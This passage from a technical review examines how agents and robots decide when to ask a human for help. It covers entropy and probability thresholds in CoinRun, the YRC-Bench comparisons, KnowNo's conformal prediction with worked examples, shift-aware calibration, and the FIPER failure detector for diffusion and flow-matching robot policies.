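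Goal misgeneralization is hard to detect by checking output uncertainty. The agent plays skilfully all the way to the wall, and skilful play usually comes with a concentrated action distribution. There is no obvious reason for the distribution to flatten as the agent passes the coin.

### Five signals and their thresholds

Trinh and colleagues trained one PPO agent, the novice, on levels with the coin at the far right. They trained another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The expert stood in for a human supervisor. The novice then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a check computed a signal from the novice's action distribution. If the signal crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step.

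The signals were the entropy, the maximum probability, the highest logit, and the probability and logit of the action the novice sampled. The last two depend partly on chance. With probabilities of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the maximum is always 0.97, but on 3% of such steps the novice samples an action with probability 0.01. A check on the sampled action would then trigger a request for help, even though the policy is confident overall.

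Probabilities, logits and entropies have different scales, so Trinh and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the values recorded while the novice played its training levels. Suppose ten recorded maximum probabilities are 0.31, 0.44, 0.58, 0.66, 0.75, 0.83, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. Two lie below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 is at the 20th percentile, and the novice would ask for help on 20% of familiar steps. For entropy, where high values signal uncertainty, the equivalent threshold is the 80th percentile. A percentile threshold therefore fixes the false-alarm rate on familiar levels, but it does not limit how many mistakes remain. Conformal thresholds can be designed to limit them.

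Helping the agent also takes the supervisor time and effort, and the amount varies widely between applications. Trinh and colleagues left this out of the reward and instead plotted average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help. One method is better than another if it earns more reward while asking equally often.

### Requests that come after the mistake

The novice did better with any of the five signals than alone, even when it asked for help very rarely. The signals did not differ significantly, which fits the earlier evidence that the choice between entropy and maximum probability matters little.

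The novice mostly asked for help too late. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, which was the real difference from its training levels, and asked most often at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin to find and that the level isn't ending as expected. A simpler possible explanation is that every successful training run ended at the coin, so the novice had little or no experience of standing at the wall without one, and reward had not taught it to prefer any action there. Sedlmeier and colleagues' hypothesis predicts high entropy in such a state. On this reading, the check detected an unfamiliar situation, but one that arose only because the novice had already missed the coin.

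When the threshold was set to flag p% of steps on familiar levels, the novice also asked for help on very close to p% of steps on new levels. If the new levels had made it more uncertain overall, it would have asked more often. The detection and false-alarm rates were therefore nearly equal at every threshold, which implies an AUROC of about 0.5 if every step on a new level counts as OOD. This inference is rough, because Trinh and colleagues did not report an AUROC and the expert's actions changed which states the novice reached. Many new frames must also have looked just like training frames, as in the PEOC test.

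### Asking at random

A check should at least outperform a rule that ignores the situation. As a baseline, Trinh and colleagues tested an agent that asked for help with the same probability at every step. At the same rate of requests, it earned significantly more reward than agents that used checks based on the action distribution.

They suspect that random requests worked better because more of them came early, before the novice had made a mistake. A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the novice reaches the wall after 100 steps and then stays there for another 100 until time runs out. Suppose also that the coin is within reach for 10 of the first 100 steps, and that one action by the expert during those 10 steps is enough to collect it. If the novice asks at random on 10% of steps, the probability of at least one request while the coin is within reach is

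1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A check based on uncertainty might also make 20 requests, but 19 of them at the wall. It would then ask on only 1% of the earlier steps, and the probability would fall to

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

Requests at the wall also help less because the expert takes over for only one step at a time. The expert may move left towards the coin, but the novice may then move right again on the next step. Trinh and colleagues propose longer handovers as future work. If the expert stayed in control until it had collected the coin, late requests would help more in CoinRun, where the character can often walk back. They still would not help after an irreversible mistake, such as dropping a glass.

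A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise the alarm too late, as in the moon-lander tests. Comparing help requests triggered by a check with requests made at random tests whether the signal identifies moments when help is useful, which is what matters in deployment.

### Looking for the coin in the observation

The action distribution hardly responded to the coin, so Trinh and colleagues looked for anomalies in the observation itself. They used Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a separate network to map familiar inputs as close as possible to a single point, then scores a new input by its distance from that point. One version received the raw game image, and the other received the features from the novice's second-to-last layer. They again set thresholds at percentiles of the scores on training levels.

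The version that used the novice's features clearly outperformed the checks on the action distribution, while the version that used raw images outperformed them only slightly. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin is hard to notice in a raw image because it covers far fewer pixels than the background, the ground and the monsters.

Neither version outperformed the random baseline. The feature-based version came closest to the baseline's reward and, like the baseline, asked for help throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. It may have succeeded as the random baseline did, by spreading out its requests, without detecting anything relevant.

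### Reference policies trained on the test levels

To find out how much room for improvement remained, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two policies directly on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, the policies chose only whether the novice or the expert acted. One policy received the raw image, and the other received the novice's internal features. Both earned far more reward than every other method, and more than the expert earned alone. Developers normally can't train a check this way because they don't have the deployment situations in advance, but the results indicate how well a check could do.

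| Input to the reference policy | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Novice's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy with access to images called the expert only when the coin was present and left the rest of the level to the novice. The policy with access to the novice's features asked less often when the coin was present. It tended to ask near ledges, where the player must decide whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there often led the expert to the coin even if the policy could not detect it.

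Trinh and colleagues conclude that the novice's internal features do not capture the coin. If so, no measure of output uncertainty can reflect whether the coin is present, because the novice computes its action distribution from these features. Two images that differ only in the coin would produce the same features and therefore the same probabilities. The drift towards the average answer that Kang and colleagues describe would not help either, because it requires features that the weights respond to less strongly, and here the features would be ordinary.

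Training did little to make the novice represent the coin, because the coin appeared only where the novice was already heading and recognising it would not have changed the best action. Trinh and colleagues think PPO more generally fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward.

The evidence for their diagnosis is indirect. They infer from one policy's failure to use the coin that the features do not represent it, but that policy may have relied on ledges because they were easier to learn from. A direct test would train a small classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is present. Other results also suggest that agents of this kind can detect the coin to some extent. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it and reach the end of the level. Their trained agents did so less often, even when the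 coin had been at the far right in every training level.

Missing information is only part of the explanation. The reference policy that received the novice's features did far better than any check on the novice's output, so those features contained enough information to choose much better moments to ask. The novice's uncertainty was a poor guide to those moments. For example, the novice could be quite certain about a jump from a ledge that carried it over the coin.

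### The YRC-Bench comparison

CoinRun with a moved coin tests only one kind of change in one game, so the same four researchers built YRC-Bench, named after the problem of learning to "yield and request control". Its first version, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments, which required training and testing more than 2,600 policies.

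| Group of environments | Number | Novice's training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: navigation on a grid | 3 | Smaller or simpler grids | Larger or more complex grids |
| Procgen: video games, including CoinRun | 11 | Easy levels | Hard levels |
| CLIPort: simulated robot manipulation | 5 | Familiar shapes and colours | New shapes and colours |

Hard levels of CoinRun have more complex terrain, which is a different change from moving the coin. The benchmark therefore mostly tests situations that are too difficult for the novice, rather than cases where it competently pursues the wrong goal.

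Unlike the earlier study, the benchmark subtracts a penalty of α·R̄ from the reward for each step on which the expert acts, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step in the test environment and α is between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1, and at α = 0.5 a run with 20 requests loses 1 point. At α = 1, handing every step to the expert earns about zero on average, because the penalty cancels the reward. A method's score is the area under the curve of its average reward plotted against α, so a good method has to work with both small and large penalties.

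A developer has to choose the threshold for asking for help before deployment, without access to the expert or the test environment. Danesh and colleagues simulate this problem in the training environment, where a deliberately undertrained copy of the novice acts as the novice and the real novice acts as the expert. They try thresholds at every tenth percentile and keep the one that yields the highest reward in this simulation. The method requires an estimate of how badly the novice will perform in the new environment. The benchmark also excludes environments where the undertrained copy did not match that performance closely enough, so its results may overstate how well thresholds chosen this way work.

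The comparison included five signals from the novice's output: maximum probability, highest logit, entropy, top-two margin and energy. None of them was consistently best, and no method of any kind came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Requesting help at random, with the request probability chosen in the same simulation, outperformed more sophisticated methods in several environments, which Danesh and colleagues call surprising.

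Signals from the novice's output significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mainly in the video games and robot tasks. Deep SVDD did better in Trinh and colleagues' study, perhaps because the kinds of change were different. A difficult jump is more likely than a moved coin to leave the novice undecided between actions.

This ranking is provisional, partly because Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with its default settings and describe its rule inconsistently. In the main text, the novice hands over control when an observation is far from the familiar ones, but in the appendix it does so when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the code followed the appendix, the novice would have asked for help in the most familiar situations. The later journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), uses the name YRC-0 for the setting in which the agent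 never interacts with the expert during training. Its abstract presents the comparison as a way to diagnose learning methods and does not rank output signals against OOD detectors.

### Where thresholds worked and where they fell short

Simple checks came close to reference policies trained on the test environment in three environments. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, on a grid that grows from 5×5 in training to 8×8 in the test. A threshold on the highest logit matched the reference policies. In LavaGap, where a wrong step into lava is fatal, a threshold on the margin and a version of Deep SVDD came closest. In Climber, a climbing video game, checks on output signals were statistically indistinguishable from the reference policies. Danesh and colleagues attribute this to the novice being confident about difficult but familiar obstacles and uncertain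 about unfamiliar gaps.

In the robot tasks, none of the simple checks scored close to the reference policies. When the task was to pack pairs of objects into boxes, thresholds on output signals scored at most 0.73, while the weakest reference policy scored 0.83 using only the novice's action distribution. The distribution therefore contained useful information that the thresholds did not use. Entropy reduces all the probabilities to one number, so it is the same for an even split between two harmless actions as for an even split between a harmless action and a disastrous one. A trained policy can learn to ask for help only in the second case. But the reference policy was trained on the test tasks, so its score doesn't show that a developer could have trained a policy to make this distinction beforehand.

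Danesh and colleagues also tested which part of the methods caused the shortfall. Choosing thresholds by their true performance in the test environment made little difference in most of the 19 environments, though CoinRun was one of the exceptions. Replacing the simple rules with policies trained in the test environment brought large gains in 10 of the 19. The main limitation was therefore that the rules were too simple.

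In 15 of the 19 environments, reference policies did better when they could see the raw observation as well as the novice's features or output. The improvement was clearest in environments with complex images. Danesh and colleagues infer that a novice trained only to act alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is both useful and easy to extract. The result for the missing coin is consistent with this.

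Agents that write software also struggle to recognise when they need help. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh et al., 2026) found that leading models scored 75–89% when given all the necessary information, but only 4–24% when they had to detect for themselves that a task was ambiguous. The benchmark measures whether a model decides to ask, not the spread of its output probabilities. Elfeki and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can close the gap in scores, so training an agent to ask may be an alternative to setting a threshold on its uncertainty.

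## A robot planner that asks a person when several actions remain plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model proposes possible next actions. The robot asks a person unless exactly one action passes a threshold. The user picks a success rate, and a calibration procedure finds a threshold that achieves it, whereas the percentile thresholds in the CoinRun study did not limit the agent's mistakes. The success rate is guaranteed only if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, and an unfamiliar input breaks that condition.

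### A multiple-choice question as an action distribution

Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on a counter, and someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". KnowNo gives the language model a list of the objects, the instruction and a few worked examples. The model writes four different candidate actions. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then prompts the model to choose the correct option, and the probabilities the model assigns to the five letters as the next word form the action distribution.

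The letters are needed because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length. If every word has a probability of 0.8, a five-word action scores 0.33 and a ten-word action scores 0.11, even if they are equally sensible. When Ren and colleagues calibrated on sentence probabilities instead of letters, the robot asked for help more often. The rate rose from 18% to 32% of tasks when instructions used unusual names for objects, and from 79% to 100% when they were vague about numbers, as in "a few blocks".

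### Conformal prediction with ten examples

KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which needs a set of calibration tasks with known correct answers. Each task gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly. Suppose that ten calibration tasks produce these scores, in order:

0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.38, 0.55, 0.70, 0.88

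Let ε be the failure rate the user will accept, here 20%, and N the number of calibration tasks, here 10. The procedure takes the score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here, 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 rounds up to position 9, where the score is 0.70. The robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

| Action distribution for a new task | Options kept | What the robot does |
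|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.07, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01) | 1 | Acts |
| (0.50, 0.36, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02) | 2 | Asks which of the two is right |
| (0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16) | 0 | Asks, then halts |

In the last row, no option reaches 0.30, so KnowNo keeps none. It asks a person for help unless it keeps exactly one option, but the person can choose only from those it keeps, so the robot has to stop.

If the new task comes from the same source as the ten calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined order. The threshold excludes the correct option only if the new score is above the ninth-lowest calibration score, in one of the top two places. The probability of that is 2/11, or 18%, which is below the permitted 20%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces higher scores and a lower threshold, so the robot keeps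 more options and asks more often.

Ten examples are too few in practice. With ε = 5%, the formula gives position 11 in a list of 10, so the robot would have to keep every option. Avoiding this takes at least 19 examples. The 18% is an average over all the sets of ten examples that a developer might collect. About one set in ten would give a threshold with a true success rate below 66%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a slightly stricter level, chosen so that 99% of calibration sets would meet the target.

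Tasks with several steps need another change, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Each calibration task gets a single score, based on the step where the correct option had the lowest probability. If the correct options had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The robot applies the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee covers the entire task. A separate 85% guarantee for each of three independent steps would cover only 61% of tasks.

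### Success rates and requests for help

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in two main settings. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes, but the prompt revealed only some of those tastes. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away items in an office kitchen. The target success rates were 75% for sorting and 85% for the kitchen.

The researchers mainly compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which uses the same probabilities without calibration. Simple Set adds options, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a fixed level. For the distribution (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) and a level of 0.8, it keeps two options and asks, whereas the threshold of 0.30 keeps one. To compare the two fairly, the researchers tuned Simple Set's level in simulation until its plans failed as often as KnowNo's.

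| Setting and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In both settings, KnowNo reached the same planning success with a request rate 14 percentage points lower. Without the tuning, Simple Set at its nominal 75% level would have asked on 87% of sorting steps. KnowNo still made at least one request in 92% of the sorting tasks.

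Prompting the model to state its own uncertainty gave less control. In simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, one version had the model list every option that might be correct, and another had it label its chosen action "certain" or "uncertain". Listing options did worst of all the methods, with only 35% success when instructions were vague about location. Labeling worked well at some success rates but gave users no setting to change if they wanted fewer failures.

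*LBAP* (2024), which describes a later planner, plots success against requests for help over a range of thresholds, much as Trinh and colleagues did. Neither it nor the KnowNo paper appears to test random requests, which did so well in CoinRun, but the kitchen figures allow an estimate. Suppose the robot asked on a random 67% of tasks, showed the person all five options and always got the right answer. It would plan correctly on those tasks and on 62% of the rest, or 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62 = 87%, the same as KnowNo. This comparison is somewhat unfair to KnowNo, because it showed people only 2.2 options on average and some of its failures were harmless halts. But it suggests that the calibrated threshold did little to identify the kitchen tasks that the model got wrong. *Introspective Planning* (2024) likewise found that KnowNo often asked unnecessarily when instructions were clear, although conformal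 prediction hit its target success rates.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration tasks, the robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks from the same distribution. It also requires that the text describe the scene correctly, the person answer correctly, and the robot be able to carry out the chosen action. The last condition failed in the kitchen, where the robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time. Its plans were correct for 87% of tasks, but some movements failed, so it completed 76%, below the target of 85%.

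The guarantee also applies to the average over all tasks. If a robot fails every task of a rare kind that makes up 10% of its work but succeeds on 95% of the others, its overall success rate is 85.5%, which still meets an 85% target.

For unfamiliar inputs, the most important condition is that the calibration tasks and new tasks come from the same distribution. If the robot moves to a different workplace, a new score is no longer equally likely to fall in any of the 11 places. The robot still keeps the correct option whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.30, but the share of new tasks where this happens could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the action distribution flattens, the robot asks or halts. But if someone in a metal workshop asks for "the file", and the model gives a folder of papers 0.85 and the metal tool 0.06, only the folder passes the threshold, so the robot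 fetches it without asking. Calibration on kitchen tasks can't prevent this, because it sets the threshold without changing the model's probabilities.

### Ambiguous instructions and unfamiliar scenes

Ren and colleagues built KnowNo for ambiguous instructions. In their experiments, the instructions didn't specify which bowl, which drawer or how many blocks the person meant, but the system had names for the objects. This uncertainty is mostly aleatoric given what the robot knows. Unlike the drone at the fork, however, the robot gains from asking, because the person knows the answer. The calibration and test tasks also came from the same list of objects and instructions, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

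In an unfamiliar scene, errors can occur before the language model is involved. In the sorting task, a separate vision system named the objects, and it often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting such items together. Otherwise, the language model could have received the wrong name and planned confidently for the wrong food. Its probabilities can't reflect an error that can't be detected from the text, just as the CoinRun agent's output could not reflect a coin missing from its internal features. Ren and colleagues call this the main limitation of the guarantee and propose including the vision system's uncertainty in the calibration.

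KnowNo can also miss ambiguity. When told to "put the soda in the drawer", with two sodas and two drawers to choose from, it kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. That was what the person wanted, but the researchers attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. This is consistent with KnowNo's guarantee, because a biased guess still counts as a success when it is right.

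Direct tests of a threshold on unfamiliar tasks have had mixed results. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, used the same score as KnowNo on exam questions with six options. For each of 16 language models, they calibrated the threshold on one subject and tested it on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The target was to keep the correct answer 90% of the time. Every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half.

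A planner in *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) did better. It was a small language model trained to plan in a grid world, with an extra penalty whenever a wrong option passed the threshold alongside the correct one. At a 95% target, the penalty lowered requests for help from 12.7% to 9.7% of steps. The paper then kept the same threshold but changed the world from an 8×8 grid with keys, balls and boxes to a 3×5 grid with traffic cones, hydrants and cars. The planner still succeeded on 98.1% of tasks, and a version trained without the penalty succeeded on 95.1%. But both versions had succeeded on 98.7% of tasks in the original world, so their success rates could fall and still meet the target. Both also asked for less help in the new world, so its tasks may have been easier. A shift in the inputs voids the guarantee, but the success rate falls only if the correct options lose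 probability.

Distribution shift can also make a robot ask for help too often. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) sets conformal thresholds on the entropy of a robot policy's output, chosen to miss at most 20% of the moments when the robot needs help. When objects were moved or unfamiliar, the thresholds caught most of these moments but raised so many false alarms that their accuracy was close to chance.

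### Thresholds that allow for a shift

Several methods adjust the threshold for new conditions, each replacing the assumption that calibration and new tasks share a distribution with a different one. Lin and colleagues give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new tasks. They convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. With equal numbers of both, an old question that the classifier assigns probability p of being new gets a weight of p/(1 − p). The weight is 1 at p = 0.5 and 3 at p = 0.75.

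In the ten-score example, suppose the two tasks with the worst scores have a weight of 3 each and the others a weight of 1. The weights add up to 14, and the method adds the largest weight again to account for the unknown new score, for a total of 17. The threshold is the first score at which the running total of weights, added from the lowest score up, reaches 80% of 17, or 13.6. The running total is 11 at the ninth score and 14 at the tenth, so the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.88, and the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.12. If all the weights were 1, the threshold would still be 0.70.

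This method raised the median success rate for all 16 models while keeping only slightly more options. It assumes that the model does about equally well on questions with similar meanings, and it needs a batch of questions from the new subject, though not their answers. A robot facing its first unfamiliar scene has no such batch. The method also doesn't restore the full guarantee, because the success rate can fall short of the target by an amount that grows with the difference between the old and new scores. Lin and colleagues note that no conformal method can stay both precise and reliable if the scores change sharply.

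Robust conformal prediction instead assumes a limit on the size of the shift. If the shift changes the probability of any event by at most r, the success rate can fall by at most r, so a developer can add r to the target in advance. With a target of 80% and r = 0.1, calibrating at 90% selects the tenth score and again gives a threshold of 0.12. With r = 0.2, the developer would have to calibrate at 100%, so the robot would keep every option and ask every time. The calibration data cannot show how large r should be for unfamiliar inputs.

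*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the extra margin needed to allow for a shift in conditions when a robot moves among other vehicles or pedestrians. Its thresholds apply to errors in predicting where others will go, not to an action distribution. It assumes that the robot can observe something that describes the shift, such as traffic density. A generative model produces calibration data for the current density, so the extra margin only has to cover that model's errors. In simulation, a threshold from one fixed dataset led to more safety violations. The method suits changes along a known scale, but an unfamiliar kind of object may not change the traffic density at all. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) also assumes a bounded shift. It enlarges the margin of error around a predicted path and triggers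 a safety override if the path could break a formal rule within that margin.

Other methods learn the threshold during deployment. The robot in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) updates its uncertainty estimate from occasional human feedback, and asks for more when the person's behaviour seems to have changed. Such methods don't require a limit on the size of the shift, but someone must supply correct answers. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the guarantees of such adaptive methods hold only on average over time. A robot could fail on its first several tasks in a new building and still meet its long-run target.

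Adjusting a threshold can itself cause a shift, because a more cautious robot meets different situations. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for groups of robots. New safety margins change how the robots behave, which can invalidate a guarantee calculated from their old behaviour. KnowNo avoids the problem within a task by calibrating on sequences of correct actions. The robot stays on such a sequence as long as its plausible options include the correct one at each step and the person chooses it when asked. After one wrong action, the robot may be in a situation that no calibration task included.

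## Robot policies that generate continuous movements

KnowNo takes its uncertainty from the probabilities of five lettered options. Many policies that move a robot arm directly have no such list, because they generate each movement by transforming random numbers. These policies still have an action distribution, but a developer can only draw samples from it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) estimates the distribution's entropy from samples and combines it with a test for unfamiliar observations. This check, called FIPER, flagged 92% of failed runs on average across five tasks, but also flagged 35% of successful ones. Sampled entropy has since proved less dependable on larger policies, and newer methods measure uncertainty in the process that turns random numbers into movements.

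### From random numbers to movements

These policies generate an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. In one of FIPER's test tasks, the policy generates 16 actions, the robot carries out the first 8, and the policy then generates a new chunk from the latest camera image. Every chunk starts as noise, with one random number for each value in the sequence.

A diffusion policy trains on demonstrated movements with added noise and learns to predict that noise. To act, it starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of many steps, 100 in FIPER's diffusion policies. A flow-matching policy trains on blends of noise and movement:

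xₛ = (1 − s)x₀ + s·x₁

Here x₀ is noise, x₁ is a demonstrated chunk, and s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean movement). The network takes the blend and the observation as input and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the noise to the movement. To generate a movement, the policy starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step along the predicted velocity. The network's flow field is the set of velocities it would predict at every possible point.

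In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, Simsir and Oguz (2026) treat a policy that generates movements from noise as a fixed function when its steps are deterministic. The same scene and noise always produce the same movement, but different noise may produce a different one. The process doesn't compute how probable the finished movement was. For flow matching, a developer could calculate this by solving another equation along the path from noise to movement, but according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, that takes too much computation for outputs with many dimensions.

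The training loss suggests how a flow-matching policy's samples would behave if the policy drifted towards the average answer. A network that ignored the observation, but still used the noisy chunk, would minimize the loss by generating each movement as often as it occurs in the whole training set. Its samples for an unfamiliar scene would scatter if the demonstrations vary widely, but if nearly all of them show the same movement, the samples would agree and the policy would look confident. None of the studies described here tests this inference from the loss.

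### Variation without confusion

If half the demonstrators moved the arm past an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that has learned the task well will generate both routes. Its samples can therefore have high variance even in a scene it handles perfectly, where each sample is a sound plan. The average of the samples would also be a poor command, since it leads straight into the obstacle.

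Researchers call such a distribution multimodal because it has several peaks, or modes. Römer and colleagues observe that the choices in robot demonstrations are usually discrete, such as which block to pick up first or whether to grasp an object from the side or from above. A competent policy's samples should therefore form a few tight clusters. Samples scattered between the clusters suggest that the policy is not producing a clear plan.

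Simsir and Oguz aim to preserve entropy over actions. They use reinforcement learning to adjust a trained policy's starting noise, and they limit the size of the adjustment. In a navigation task with four equally good goals, a method without this limit can end up pursuing only a few of them. Entropy would then fall because the policy had lost useful alternatives. A developer who adapts a policy this way would probably need to reset any entropy threshold afterwards.

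### Estimating entropy from samples

Römer and colleagues designed their action-chunk entropy score to distinguish clustered action samples from scattered ones. At each decision, the policy generates between 30 and 256 chunks for the same observation, depending on the task. For each future step, the method divides the space of sampled gripper positions into cells of fixed width and counts the samples in each. It uses each cell's share of the samples as a probability in the usual entropy formula. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and 1 bit equals 0.69 nats. The score sums the entropies over all steps in the chunk and over a window of recent decisions, so that a single high-entropy decision doesn't trigger an alarm.

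Consider eight samples of the gripper's sideways position at one step, with the obstacle at 0 and cells 2 cm wide.

| Sampled positions (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| −9.0, −8.8, −8.5, −8.2, 8.2, 8.5, 8.8, 9.0 | 8.6 | 1 |
| −8.0, −5.5, −3.5, −1.0, 0.5, 3.0, 5.0, 7.5 | 5.0 | 3 |

In the first row, four samples share the leftmost cell and four share the rightmost, which gives 1 bit. In the second, every sample has its own cell, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The standard deviation ranks the two cases in the wrong order. If the same pattern holds at all eight steps of a chunk, the scores are 8 and 24 bits.

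Handling each step separately keeps the number of cells manageable, because a single histogram over whole chunks would need far more samples. However, the score then ignores how the steps within a sample relate to each other. If every sample jumped to the opposite side between two steps, the clusters would swap places and the total would still be 8 bits.

The fork also scores 1 bit per step, while a single clear route scores zero, so the method reduces the effect of legitimate choices but doesn't remove it. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that highly varied demonstrations can increase entropy even in successful runs, which raises the threshold and causes the method to miss more failures.

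### Adding a score for the observation

FIPER's second score comes from random network distillation, a method for detecting novelty. A network with fixed random weights converts the policy's internal features into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list on observations from successful runs. The score is the second network's error, which is usually larger on unfamiliar features. Römer and colleagues found that using the policy's features worked much better than using raw images. Using these features filters out visual details that don't affect the policy's actions.

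FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores, each summed over its window, exceed their thresholds. A policy may succeed in an unfamiliar scene, and its actions may be briefly uncertain during a successful run, so using either score alone would raise more false alarms.

FIPER sets its thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold. Two use conformal prediction to limit the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, provided that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The combined rule stays within this limit because the two scores can't both cross their thresholds more often than either one does. The third kind sets a separate threshold for each time step from the average and spread of the scores at that step. The limit doesn't apply here because a run has many chances to cross a threshold.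 FIPER's main results use this kind.

### How well the combined check worked

The simulated tasks were sorting two blocks into boxes, stacking a block and pushing a T-shaped object into position. A real arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape, and a real mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. To provoke failures, the researchers changed object sizes, target positions, how the rope lay and where the chair started.

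FIPER was compared with four baselines. logpZO estimates how improbable the observation's features are, and PCA-kmeans measures their distance from clusters of familiar features. RND-A applies random network distillation to the actions. STAC compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, on the theory that an uncertain policy's planned actions keep changing. Accuracy in the table is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Detection time is the time before a correct alarm, as a share of the maximum run length.

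| Check | Failures flagged | Successes left alone | Accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER (both scores) | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Action-chunk entropy only | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Observation score only | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| logpZO | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| STAC | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| RND-A | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

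Removing the observation score lowers accuracy from 0.78 to 0.74, and removing entropy lowers it to 0.67. Using either score alone gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. With the same time-varying thresholds, an alarm that either score could trigger flagged every failure but also 95% of the successes.

FIPER's lead over the baselines depends heavily on the two real tasks. The three simulated tasks made up 1,500 of the 1,540 test runs, and FIPER's accuracy on them was 0.66, 0.73 and 0.71, against 0.67, 0.75 and 0.71 for the best baseline on each. No single baseline did well on all three. On the real rope and chair tasks, with 20 test runs each, FIPER's accuracy was 0.85 and 0.96, against 0.67 and 0.92 for the best baselines. The observation score helped mainly in the chair task, where it raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.96, and added no more than 0.01 in the simulated tasks.

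Much of the difference in speed comes from the choice of threshold. Römer and colleagues gave each method the window and threshold type that scored best across the test tasks, which for logpZO and STAC was a constant conformal threshold. With a constant threshold, FIPER's accuracy falls to 0.73 and its detection time rises to 0.45, later than either baseline. It also flags 13% of successful runs, although the researchers set the threshold to flag between 1% and 10%. The conformal limit does not cover the altered scenes included in the test runs.

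For a reliable robot that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, FIPER's average rates imply about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones. Römer and colleagues say FIPER's accuracy may be too low for an assembly line, where false alarms are expensive.

### Entropy on larger policies

FIPER's experiments used policies trained for a single task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* applied action-chunk entropy to larger policies trained on many tasks. Entropy detected failed runs with an average accuracy of only 0.61. Across three policies, the rank correlations between a task's failure rate and entropy at the start of a run were 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29, so for the last policy entropy tended to be higher on the easier tasks.

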